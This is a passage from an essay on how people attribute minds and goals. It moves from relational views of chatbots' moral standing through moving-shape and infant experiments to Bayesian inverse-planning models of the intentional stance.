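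The idea has some support from how we treat human beings. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* draws on an argument by Cora Diamond, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein. A vegetarian who objects only to killing animals for food shouldn't object to eating a sheep that died in an accident. But nobody thinks of people who die in accidents as food. This can't be because eating them would hurt them, since the dead can't suffer. Diamond thinks that not eating people is part of our idea of a fellow human being.

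Relational accounts don't show that a robot is an agent. America Magazine's *Is a chatbot a tool or a person?* describes communities that regard rivers and mountains as persons, even as kin, and treat them differently as a result. A river might deserve protection because of its place in people's lives even if it has no beliefs. The same could be true of a robot that has been in a family's home for years.

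The slave tribe is a harder case for relational accounts than for Wittgenstein's. If moral standing comes from relationships, and the masters relate to their slaves as they would to machines, the slaves seem to have no standing among the masters. A defender could reply that the slaves' relationships with one another also count, and that the masters' relationship with them is a bad one. But to call it bad, the defender has to say what the masters owe the slaves, and would naturally mention that the slaves can suffer, which is the kind of property relational accounts were meant to do without.

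### When design produces the attitude

Companies can design machines to make people respond to them as persons. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) observe that chatbots can "come alive" for their users, partly by seeming to take on a persona, and can then tell them to do harmful things. This may take very little technology. Cardiff University's *philosophical foundations for chatbot regulation* warns that designers can trick people into trusting a system, and describes Dr. Sbaitso, a digital "psychologist" from the 1990s that gave ready-made replies to keywords. Nobody would say that Dr. Sbaitso deserved the participant attitude, but if having the attitude were enough, we couldn't say that a user who confided in it had made a mistake.

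Wittgenstein's followers can reply that confiding in a program for an evening isn't an attitude towards a soul. That attitude runs through a whole life with other people, and a response to a keyword program borrows from it, much as Williams suggests. This reply handles Dr. Sbaitso fairly well, but it works less well for a companion that someone talks to every day for years. The longer the relationship lasts and the more it affects what the person does, the less their response looks borrowed.

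Shanahan, by contrast, thinks that how the machine works also matters. If you hear a scream and then learn it was a recording, you stop worrying. He adds that if someone manipulates a community into believing that chatbots care about them, the community's agreement isn't informed and doesn't count. O'Connor's reading of Cavell suggests otherwise, because the craftsman also built in everything his friend did, and Cavell didn't think this settled whether the friend was in pain.

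Learning how a machine works doesn't always change how people respond to it. Spark Dialog's *My Friend the Chatbot* quotes a developer called Ahmad, who had programmed a chatbot and knew that it "was not real". It still felt so real that he sometimes had to turn off his computer and take a break. Wittgenstein expected that someone who learned in a physiology lesson that human beings are automatons would also keep responding to them as before. Since people's reactions can stay the same in both cases despite what they learn, we can't judge from those reactions which response is appropriate. To say that Ahmad's chatbot didn't deserve his response and that our friends deserve ours, we have to treat what we know about how each works as evidence.

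## Experiments with moving shapes and with infants

Psychologists have produced responses like Ahmad's using only cardboard triangles. Because they control exactly how the triangles move, they can find out which movements produce the response and test whether reasoning is involved.

### Heider and Simmel's film

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) used a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The triangles collide several times, the disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle goes in after it. The disc gets out and leaves with the small triangle. The large triangle then hits the walls until they break.

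Three groups of female undergraduates each watched the film twice. Heider and Simmel asked the 34 students in the first group only to "write down what happened in the picture". Thirty-three described the actions of living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a girl. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

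The 36 viewers in the second group were told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. They then answered questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" Thirty-five used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. These answers show how much viewers agree about the shapes' characters. Only the first group's reports are evidence of whether viewers see characters without being told to.

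A third group, of 44 people, had the same instruction but saw the film backwards. All except two described human actions, though their stories varied much more. In one, an executioner visits a prisoner in a cell, and in another, Man struggles with Woman, Evil and Fate.

Heider and Simmel also worked out which features of the film produced which descriptions. When the large triangle reaches the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. If the film runs backwards, the small triangle seems to hit the large one. But whichever way the film runs, viewers always see the shapes moving the door, because the door never moves unless a shape is touching it.

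The motives viewers attribute depend on even more of the surrounding events. A disc that enters a rectangle could be hiding, chasing someone or being pushed. Most viewers thought it was hiding, because the triangles were fighting at the time. Similarly, we see a chase when a dog runs behind a rabbit through long grass, but not when a small rabbit runs behind a big one.

This dependence on context doesn't necessarily mean that viewers reason their way to a motive. How we see a colour also depends on its surroundings, and few people would call that reasoning. Heider and Simmel used "perception" for any cognitive response to a stimulus, and wrote that their experiments couldn't show which processes were involved.

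### Why descriptions can't separate seeing from reasoning

A student who writes that the triangle chased the disc may have seen a chase, may have seen a triangle moving along behind a disc and decided that "chased" was a good word for it, or may have been joking. One of Heider and Simmel's students wrote about "our hero and his sweet" and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation. She described the shapes as feeling love and anger, but presumably didn't believe that they felt either.

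Children's descriptions also depend on the question they are asked. Hofrichter, Mueller and Rutherford (2021), in *Children's Perception of Animacy*, showed 72 children eight clips of a red dot chasing one or two green dots. They asked half the children to say what they saw and the other half to say what the dots were doing. Among five-year-olds, 33% of phrases described the dots as animate with the first question and 80% with the second. For seven- and nine-year-olds, the shares were about two-thirds and four-fifths, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The youngest children may have seen the chase but preferred to talk about colours, or they may have needed the second question to notice it. Hofrichter and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit both explanations.

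Asking for a rating instead of a description doesn't solve the problem. People usually rate a dot as more alive if it starts moving by itself, changes speed or turns without hitting anything. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, reviews these cues and thinks that vision detects them automatically, but concedes that ratings can't separate vision from later reasoning. People know that animals start moving by themselves and pebbles don't, so they could work out the expected rating from that knowledge.

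Benjamin van Buren and Brian Scholl proposed a "blindfold test" in 2024 to check for this, in which researchers describe the display in words to people who never see it. If these people give the same ratings as those who watched, the ratings provide no evidence of anything special about seeing the display.

### Finding the chaser

Other researchers measured how well people performed a task instead of asking for their opinions. In 2009, Tao Gao, George Newman and Scholl showed people a crowd of moving discs in which one disc, the "wolf", might be chasing another, the "sheep". Viewers had to say whether there was a chase. The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a straight line to the sheep. At 0°, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep. Above 30°, according to Parovel, people could no longer detect the chase, even though the wolf was still pursuing the sheep.

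The wolf's path was still related to the sheep's at these larger angles, so people seem to detect a particular kind of approach, not just any relation between two paths. This is easier to explain if the visual system uses a rule of thumb to detect chasing than if people consider all the evidence about who is following whom.

*Can a hole have a goal?* used a later version of the task, in which the viewer controlled the sheep and had to escape. People easily escaped from shapes that headed straight for them. They were often caught by shapes whose heading varied by up to 60° or 120° either way, because they didn't notice them approaching. When the heading varied by up to 180°, people were safe again, because the chaser strayed too much to reach them. The pattern was similar when the chasers looked like holes in a surface instead of solid objects, though people noticed and escaped from objects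 more often.

Detecting a chase takes effort, however. Psychologists measure the difficulty of a search by how much longer it takes with each item added to the display. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, this extra time was twice as long for finding chasing objects as for finding objects of the same colour. People had to search the display a few items at a time. Once they found the chase, they might still have recognised it without deliberate reasoning, just as we can recognise a face without reasoning after searching a crowd for it.

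A bigger difficulty is that someone can do well at these tasks without attributing a goal to anything. A radar operator could program a computer to report whenever one dot keeps heading for another, and the program wouldn't need a concept of wanting. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) describes a model by Shu and colleagues that had no explicit goals or intentions but accurately predicted when people would judge that moving shapes were interacting. Although performance tasks reduce the chance that people are reasoning about what to say, they also make it less certain that people are attributing agency.

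### The wolfpack effect

In 2010, Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl made moving shapes look more or less purposeful without changing their paths. They filled a screen with arrow-like darts that moved at random but always pointed at a green disc, which the viewer steered with a mouse. The darts seemed to hunt the disc like a pack of wolves. For comparison, they also used darts that always pointed at right angles to the disc. These turned just as much but didn't seem to hunt it.

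In one experiment, players had to escape from a white disc hidden among six others that looked the same. The experimenters added seven darts and told players to ignore them. The white disc caught players more often when the darts pointed at the player. In another experiment, players had to avoid touching any shape. The shapes pointed at the player in two quarters of the screen and sideways in the other two. When the shapes were discs with two red "eyes", players spent 46.9% of their time in the quarters where the eyes faced them, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

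van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, made the darts irrelevant to the player's task. People moved a cursor around the screen to collect dots of food that appeared one at a time. They did worse when the darts turned to face the cursor, although the darts had nothing to do with collecting food. It is hard to see why anyone would choose to reason about the darts in this game, so the effect was probably involuntary.

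But players may have avoided darts that faced them because those darts seemed nearer, not because they saw the darts as hunters. Šimkovic and Träuble (2014), in *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*, noticed that Gao's program rotated each dart around the notch in its tail. If people see the middle of a dart as further forward than the notch, a dart that turns to face them also seems to come closer.

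The experimenters tested this on 41 students, some of whom saw darts and others discs with eyes. To find out where people located a shape, they asked the students to keep a green disc halfway between two moving shapes. The students stayed slightly too far from a dart that pointed at them, as if its middle were 0.25 degrees of visual angle in front of the notch. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) When the students played the game with the four quarters, they showed the original effect, spending 47.8% of their time near the darts that faced them. The experimenters then moved the point around which the darts turned, and estimated that the effect would disappear if this point were 0.2 degrees nearer the nose, which is close to where people saw the middle of the dart.

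This explains well why players avoided the darts in that game. It is less obvious how it would explain the experiment in which players had to ignore the darts and escape something else, or the one in which they collected food.

Šimkovic and Träuble found no wolfpack effect with the discs that had eyes, since players spent 50.4% of their time in the quarters where the eyes faced them. They attribute this to a lack of motivation, because they added a beep whenever the player touched a shape only in the later sessions with darts. Yet when people had to stay halfway between two of these discs, they again kept too far from the one facing them, by about as much as with the darts. A disc is the same shape all round, so this must have been due to the eyes. The simpler explanation may therefore still require people to treat one side of a shape as its front, though this is much less than treating the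 shape as a hunter.

*Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection* (Kawabe, 2025) compared ratings and performance directly. In the first experiment, 187 people watched a triangle with two dots for eyes. About half rated how much it moved like a live animal, and the others rated how intentional its movement seemed. Both ratings were higher when the triangle moved in the direction its eyes faced, even if a flat side was in front.

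In the second experiment, 22 people each watched 720 three-second clips of eight triangles and a green disc, and said whether one of the triangles was chasing the disc. If eyes make a triangle look like a pursuer, the real chaser should be harder to find when every triangle's eyes face the disc. It was not detectably harder. Kawabe concludes that people probably gave the higher ratings because of what they inferred from the eyes, not because the triangles looked different to them. But the experiment had only enough participants to detect a large effect, so a small effect on vision remains possible.

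### Animals that turn into boots

Still pictures provide the best evidence that vision distinguishes living from nonliving things even when nobody has mentioned the difference. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone used generative AI to make pictures whose subject changes when they are rotated. One looks like a dog one way up and a boot when turned on its side, and another looks like either an elephant or a sofa. The animal and the object in each picture therefore have the same curves and textures, unlike those in earlier experiments.

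In a memory task, people saw five of these pictures for a second, waited three seconds, and then had to find the one that had changed. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when an animal had replaced an object, or an object an animal, than when the new picture was of the same kind as the old one, such as a dog replacing a rabbit. In a search task, they found an animal among objects, or an object among animals, about 108 milliseconds faster than they found something among others of its own kind. Written words such as "dog" and "boot" and blank outlines of the pictures gave no such advantage. So neither knowing that dogs are animals nor the angle of the shapes explains the result.

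Boger and Firestone acknowledge that people may have been distinguishing natural from manufactured things, since they didn't test pictures of rocks or trees. In any case, an elephant in a picture isn't doing anything, and someone can see that it is an animal without attributing any goal to it.

### How long infants look

Infants can't tell a story to please an experimenter, so researchers measure where and how long they look. Typically, researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant gets bored and looks away sooner. They then show two new events and time how long the infant looks at each. Longer looking suggests that the infant found an event new or unexpected. For example, infants look longer at a ball that seems to pass through a wall than at one that stops when it hits the wall.

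Infants may also look longer at something just because it looks different. A good experiment therefore makes the event that should surprise them look more like what they have already seen than the expected event does.

In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds a small ball jumping over a barrier to reach a larger one, until the infants got bored. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed two test events. In one, the small ball jumped as before. In the other, it went straight to the large ball, which the infants hadn't seen it do. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar. Other infants, who had first seen the ball jump when the barrier wasn't in its way, didn't look longer at the jump, so the first group probably hadn't just found jumping more interesting. The first group seems to have expected the ball to take the shortest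 available route to the other one.

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment tested what infants notice when someone reaches for a toy. A hand repeatedly grasped one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either left for the ball or right for the bear. Infants looked longer when the hand made the same movement as before but grasped a different toy. According to Torabian and Grossman, infants do this by five months. They didn't do it when a rod, rather than a hand, touched the toy, so they weren't responding only to which toy was touched.

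Shari Liu and colleagues showed in 2017 that ten-month-olds also notice how much effort an agent makes. A cartoon character jumped over a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump over a medium one. To reach a second target, it jumped over the medium barrier but refused a high one. Then the character could go to either target with no barrier in the way. Infants looked longer when it went to the target for which it had made less effort, as if they had expected it to prefer the other. Liu's team got the same result with steeper ramps and wider gaps. The infants had never seen the character choose between the two targets, so they had to compare what it would do to reach each one.

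Even younger infants may attribute goals to things that don't look like people or animals. In an experiment by Yuyan Luo that Torabian and Grossman describe, three-month-olds watched a box repeatedly move by itself towards a cone, and showed more interest when it approached a new object instead. Studies with human hands found this ability only at five months, so infants don't seem to attribute goals to people first and then to boxes. This is hard to reconcile with Mill's argument from analogy as an account of how we learn about minds, because a box has very little in common with an infant.

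### Goals without beliefs

Gergely and his colleagues called their 1995 paper *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. He and Csibra later argued that one-year-olds may be doing something simpler, which they called taking the "teleological stance". An infant who takes this stance relates three things to one another:

- the action, such as a jump
- the goal, such as being next to the large ball
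- the constraints of the situation, such as a barrier in the way.

The infant assumes that agents reach their goals as efficiently as the situation allows. An infant who knows any two of the action, the goal and the situation can use this assumption to infer the third. If the ball jumps over a barrier, the infant can work out where it is going. If the infant knows where the ball is going and sees no barrier, the infant expects it to go straight. If the infant knows the goal and the ball jumps where part of the scene is hidden, the infant can infer that there is probably something there to jump over. The infant can see the ball as moving "in order to" reach the other ball without thinking that it wants anything.

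The infant can do all this without thinking about the ball's beliefs. It skips Dennett's step of working out what the system ought to believe and uses the facts instead. This works as long as the agent knows what the infant knows, but it fails when the agent is mistaken. To make sense of someone searching an empty box, the infant has to reason from the situation as that person believes it to be, not as it is. Gergely and Csibra call this the "mentalistic" stance and think that it develops later. It replaces goals with desires and constraints with beliefs, but keeps the assumption that agents act efficiently.

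The teleological stance doesn't fit easily into either family of accounts. As in an inference, the infant draws a conclusion from what it observes, but the conclusion is about a future state of the world, in which the two balls are together, and not about a hidden state of the ball. It also depends on an assumption of efficiency that the infant applies to the ball without first checking that the assumption is warranted, which is much closer to what Dennett describes. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues, however, consider even this early understanding of goals to be mentalistic. The disagreement is partly about the word "mentalistic", since both sides accept that infants understand goals before beliefs.

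Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly have described something in between, which they call a minimal theory of mind. It replaces belief with "registration". You register an object at a place if you encountered it there and haven't encountered it anywhere else since. An infant who assumes that people act as though things are where they registered them can predict that Sally will look for her toy where she left it, even though someone has moved it. The infant needs to keep track only of a person, an object and a place. Registration fails as a substitute for belief when someone is wrong about what an object is. If Sally doesn't know that the man in the hat is her uncle, she can believe that her uncle is at home and that the man in the hat is in the garden. A registration links her to one man and can't represent him in two ways. Butterfill and Apperly therefore predict that infants will fail tests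 of this kind even if they pass tests about location.

### Do infants understand false beliefs?

Several experiments that don't require an answer in words suggest that children understand false beliefs long before they can pass Wimmer and Perner's test. In one, described by Torabian and Grossman, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a person who hadn't seen a toy being moved to another box. The infants looked longer when this person reached for the box that now held the toy, as if they had expected the person to reach for the original box by mistake. Luca Surian and colleagues found a similar result with 13-month-olds who watched an animated caterpillar look for food.

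In an experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues, a toy was moved from one box to another, and 18-month-olds then saw an adult trying to open the empty box. If the adult had seen the toy move, the children usually helped to open the empty box, presumably because they inferred that the adult wanted something other than the toy. If the adult hadn't seen it move, the children led the adult to the box with the toy. This is impressive because the children had to do something different from what the adult was doing, and the right help depended on what the adult had seen.

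These results have been hard to repeat. In 2018, Cristina Crivello and Diane Poulin-Dubois failed to replicate Buttelmann's result. That same year, Louisa Kulke and colleagues had little success replicating results from several tests that measure where people look before someone acts, even with adults.

A finding on goal attribution has also failed to replicate. Erin Cannon and Woodward had reported that after the toys change places, 11-month-olds look ahead to the toy that a hand grasped before. When Ganglmayer and colleagues repeated this in two laboratories in 2019, the infants looked ahead to the toy's old place instead. This makes it less likely that infants routinely use goals to predict what people will do next. It doesn't refute Woodward's 1998 result, because an infant might notice that a hand has grasped the wrong toy without being able to predict which toy it will grasp.

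The largest replication tested Kiley Hamlin's finding that infants prefer a shape that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Thirty-seven laboratories in the ManyBabies collaboration tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and could use the results of 567. Among those who saw a climber, 49.3% chose the helper, as expected if they chose at random. This makes the original preference much weaker evidence that infants understand what the climber is trying to do, although they might understand it and not care who helps.

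### Minds or rules about behaviour

Even a result that always replicates may have another explanation. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that the infants in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment may have known only that people look for things where they last saw them. Someone who follows this rule will expect the same thing as someone who understands false beliefs. The earlier experiments may have similar explanations. Perhaps the infants in Gergely's experiment had learned that things that move by themselves take the shortest way around obstacles, and those in Woodward's had linked a hand with a bear.

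Researchers who study animals have argued about this for longer. Brian Hare and colleagues found that a low-ranking chimpanzee will go for food that a dominant one can't see, but tends to leave food that both can see. The chimpanzee may know what its rival sees, or it may have learned to avoid food that a dominant animal has been facing with nothing in between.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk pointed out that this problem arises however careful the experiment is. No animal can directly observe that another animal sees something. A chimpanzee that works out what its rival sees must do so from something it can observe, such as which way the rival is facing, and then predict what the rival will do. A critic can always propose that the chimpanzee predicts the behaviour directly from the observation, without working out what the rival sees. A chimpanzee that did this would behave in the same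 way as one that reasoned about seeing. Adding controls doesn't help, because each control gives the chimpanzee another observation on which to base a rule.

One reply, from Andrew Whiten, is that the middle step reduces the number of rules an animal needs. Suppose there are four signs that a rival has seen some food, and five things it might do as a result. An animal that links every sign directly to every action needs 4 × 5 = 20 rules. An animal that links each sign to "has seen it", and "has seen it" to each action, needs only 4 + 5 = 9. If the animal then learns a fifth sign and immediately expects all five actions, that is good evidence for an internal state that unifies its expectations. This test resembles the rule that we should speak of beliefs only when they unify otherwise unrelated episodes. The animal might still think of the rival's state as only a way of being dangerous near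 food.

Cecilia Heyes suggested a test that depends on the observer's own experience. Atsushi Senju and colleagues used a version of it in 2011. They gave some 18-month-olds an opaque blindfold to try on, and gave others one that looked the same but was transparent from the inside. All the infants then watched someone wearing such a blindfold while a toy was removed. Only the infants who had tried the opaque blindfold looked ahead to where this person would wrongly expect the toy to be. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so a rule about visible behaviour alone can't explain why their expectations differed. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues got a similar result with great apes in 2019, using a barrier that looked solid from a distance.

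These are the best experiments against a simple behaviour rule. A critic could say that the infants had learned what they couldn't do with the blindfold on and expected the same of others, but predicting other people's behaviour from one's own case is already a good part of what simulation theory describes. A more serious worry is that both experiments measured where the observer looked before someone acted, the kind of measure that Kulke and colleagues found unreliable.

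The problem affects adults as well as infants and animals, even though adults can tell us that they are thinking about beliefs. An arrow slowed adults down as much as a human figure did. Those adults could have explained what a belief is, but they still seem to have been following a rule about direction.

### What the onlooker is entitled to think

If these findings are roughly right, the onlooker at the bus stop probably didn't reason step by step from the woman's movements to her goal. People are sensitive from an early age to things that move by themselves, and before their first birthday they seem to expect agents to take efficient routes. An adult could therefore see with very little thought that someone is heading for a bus. To conclude that she is late for work, or annoyed with the driver, the onlooker needs to use the rest of the story, as Heider and Simmel's students did when they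 decided why the disc went into the house.

The experiments still allow for rapid unconscious inference. A theory-theorist can say that the infant's assumption of efficiency is the first part of a theory, and researchers who model goal attribution as inverse planning turn the same assumption into a calculation. The experiments count against conscious reasoning and against the idea that everyone starts from their own mind to understand others. They help less in choosing between unconscious inference and a stance like Dennett's, because both would lead an infant to be surprised by a pointless jump.

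These experiments have hardly tested the attitude that Wittgenstein and Strawson had in mind. A player who steers away from a dart hasn't responded to it as a person. Torabian and Grossman mention a study in which some people felt sympathy for circles that seemed to struggle uphill and rooted for them. That is a little closer to the attitude, though as far as one can tell, nobody felt obliged to help.

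Finding faster reactions, or the same reactions in younger infants, wouldn't show whether an attribution is justified either. Heider and Simmel made their film by placing cardboard shapes on a sheet of glass, photographing them, moving them slightly and photographing them again. The students wrote that the large triangle was angry and wanted the disc. They were wrong, but the same ability leads the onlooker to think, correctly, that the woman wants to catch the bus. To explain why the onlooker's belief is justified but a belief in the triangle's anger wouldn't be, we have to know what usually produces such movements in the street and what produced them in the film, which the students could have learned by asking how it was made.

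## Mathematical models of attributing goals

The same movement can have many different causes, so it matters how common each cause is. A woman running along the pavement might be trying to catch a bus, exercising or getting away from someone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, combines how common each cause is with how well it explains what the onlooker saw. Cognitive scientists use the rule to model how people work out one another's goals, and computer scientists have used it to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation.

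### Planning in reverse

Someone who plans starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the prior, is how probable the goal was before the agent acted. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal | actions), the posterior, is how probable the goal is given those actions. It comes from multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each possible goal, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1.

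To calculate the likelihood, a modeller has to specify what someone with a given goal would do. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) assume that agents are roughly rational, an idea they trace to Dennett. In their mazes, an agent can stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Until the agent reaches its goal, it receives a penalty of 1 for each straight move or pause and √2 for each diagonal move, so a rational agent takes the shortest route. The model allows for mistakes by making better actions more probable but not certain.

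The agent in this model knows the whole maze, so the observer doesn't have to consider its beliefs. Baker and colleagues took this simplification from Gergely and Csibra's account of the teleological stance in infants.

### Comparing the models with people

Baker and colleagues showed people animated agents moving through simple mazes. In one experiment, people judged an agent's goal while it was still moving. In another, they judged what its goal had been earlier, and in a third, they predicted what it would do next.

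The results depend on which goals the observer considers. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back. If she has had only one goal all along, she must have been walking erratically. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind, and if they can include errands on the way, she may have just posted a letter. The experimenters tried a prior for each of these possibilities, and a rule of thumb based only on how the agent was moving. They concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in simple mazes, and are flexible about what kinds of goal they consider.

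Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added beliefs to the model. In one of their scenarios, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking places for them. He sees the Korean truck in the nearer one, walks past it, and goes round a building until he can see the farther one, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He then goes back to the Korean truck. Sixteen people who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably round the corner. The model's ratings were similar.

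The Mexican truck never appears, so nobody could have reached this conclusion just by looking for what the student was heading towards. The model reaches it by considering many combinations of beliefs, desires and situations. For a single step, the calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

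Read from right to left, the model describes a student who starts with certain beliefs and desires, sees what is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs, and takes a step that makes sense given what he now believes and wants.

The experimenters compared this model with three simpler ones. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in another, he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third links his movements directly to people's ratings without representing his mind, using ten adjustable weights in one experiment and 48 in the other. The full model predicted people's ratings accurately in both experiments, and the comparisons showed that each of its parts contributed. This is evidence against the idea that people usually predict one another by smart behaviour-reading, since a rule based only on behaviour did worse even with many adjustable weights.

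The experiment is weaker evidence about how people arrive at their ratings. The experimenters predict the ratings by treating people as rational observers who follow Bayes' rule, which is close to taking the intentional stance towards them. But someone could give the same ratings without calculating any probabilities, by imagining being the student, as simulation theorists suggest.

### A dot in a corridor

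A small example shows what inverse planning can and can't establish. A dot is in a corridor with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right. Suppose the dot is seeking one of these goals and each step lowers its utility by 1. A step the wrong way leaves it two steps further from its goal than a step the right way would. Suppose this makes the odds of a step the right way e² to 1, which is a probability of e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88.

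Consider three hypotheses with equal priors: the dot seeks A, it seeks B, or it is a device that always moves left. The dot takes three steps to the left. Someone then swaps the goals so that A is on the right. After the swap, the dot steps right.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of three left steps | Posterior after three left steps | Posterior after the swap and a right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
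| Seeks A | 0.33 | 0.88³ = 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.9997 |
| Seeks B | 0.33 | 0.12³ = 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Always moves left | 0.33 | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |

After three left steps, the probability that the dot is a device is 0.59, against 0.41 for a seeker, because a seeker would go the wrong way about once in eight steps and this dot hasn't. If it kept moving left, the probability of a device would rise to 0.78 after ten steps and 0.93 after twenty. So the more reliably the dot approaches A in the same circumstances, the less it looks like an agent. To tell an agent from a device, we have to vary the circumstances, as researchers did in the infant studies when they removed the barrier or swapped the toys.

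The swap rules out only the device we thought of. Another device, programmed to move left three times and then right, predicts all four steps with certainty, whereas "seeks A" gives them a probability of only 0.60. But there are sixteen such four-step programs, and before the dot moved we had no reason to expect this one. If the sixteen together have the same prior probability as "seeks A", split equally among them, then after the four steps "seeks A" is nearly ten times as probable as all the programs combined. If we keep swapping the goals and extend the programs to match, each further step towards A multiplies this ratio by about 1.76.

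The example treats the intentional stance as a hypothesis, whereas Dennett describes it as something we decide to adopt. Evidence can raise or lower the probability that the dot is an agent, just as it can for the probability that the dot is a device.

Rationality is different, because we assumed it before making any inference. We didn't get the figure of 0.88 from watching the dot. A perverse seeker of B, which steps away from B 88% of the time, would behave exactly like a rational seeker of A, however often we swapped the goals. We prefer the rational seeker only because we assume that agents tend to act in ways that get them what they want, much as Davidson's interpreter has to assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. An observer might defend this assumption from their own case, since people seem to know what they want without watching themselves, but this is the argument from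 analogy again.

Inverse planning therefore combines the two families of accounts. The observer infers which goal the dot has, and even whether it has one, but must first decide what having a goal would lead the dot to do.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) generalises this comparison. It describes a device by how it responds to inputs and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a curve. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. The part of it that picks moves without looking ahead is far easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

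In Orseau and colleagues' model, an observer watches a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer starts with a probability of one half that the triangle is an agent and one half that it is a device. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it. A device looks up each step in a table, according to what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are more than 10¹⁴ possible tables, and the observer considers them all. The odds below follow from the likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues report.

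| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a table of simple reactions would rarely have got the triangle there. The odds for random movement are less informative, because the method compares only two descriptions and neither fits random movement well.

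The outcome also depends on which possibilities the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. The observer classed it as an agent if agents could change their goals, but would otherwise have found the device description better. When the triangle followed the walls, the observer classed it as a device, but the observer's list of goals included only the four balloons, so it never considered staying near the walls as a goal.

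Orseau and colleagues accept that agency, as they define it, is relative to an observer's knowledge and computing power. An observer with unlimited computing time could describe any agent as a device by adding a program that works out what a rational agent would do. Calling something an agent would then never shorten the description by more than the length of that program. Nozick's Martians are roughly this kind of observer. Human observers have limited computing time, so how long a calculation takes also matters to them.

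### Consistent beliefs, and too many of them

Other researchers don't compare predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, suppose that we already know how a machine works, and check whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the whole state of the world.) An interpretation passes if it meets three conditions:

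- Each internal state stands for a set of probabilities about some hidden world.
- When an input arrives, the machine moves to a state that stands for the probabilities Bayes' rule would give.
- The machine's output is always the best action for an agent with those probabilities and a particular goal.

In one example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. If this number is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, a formula changes it to 0.648. The formula has no term for beliefs, but the number can be interpreted as the probability that a hidden switch is on. Suppose the machine's last action lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.45, and input 1 arrives with probability 0.9 when the switch is on and 0.4 when it is off. Bayes' rule then gives (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4), which is also 0.648. The two calculations agree for other numbers and inputs too. The machine also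 changes its output at 0.1188, the same threshold at which a rational agent seeking certain rewards would change its action.

The switch is part of the interpretation and doesn't have to exist. If the machine is connected to something different, we can still attribute consistent but false beliefs to it. Unlike Dennett, Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to match what happens inside the machine. But this requirement may not exclude Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list of conversations. A state that records the whole conversation so far also fixes what a rational agent would believe after hearing it.

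McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's outward behaviour, but suppose that we know how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. They ask which goals and beliefs about its surroundings would make this behaviour the best possible. Every system has at least one such interpretation. If a system doesn't behave randomly, we can always say it believes that doing anything else would make success impossible, much as we can say that a lectern stays where it is because it is content there.

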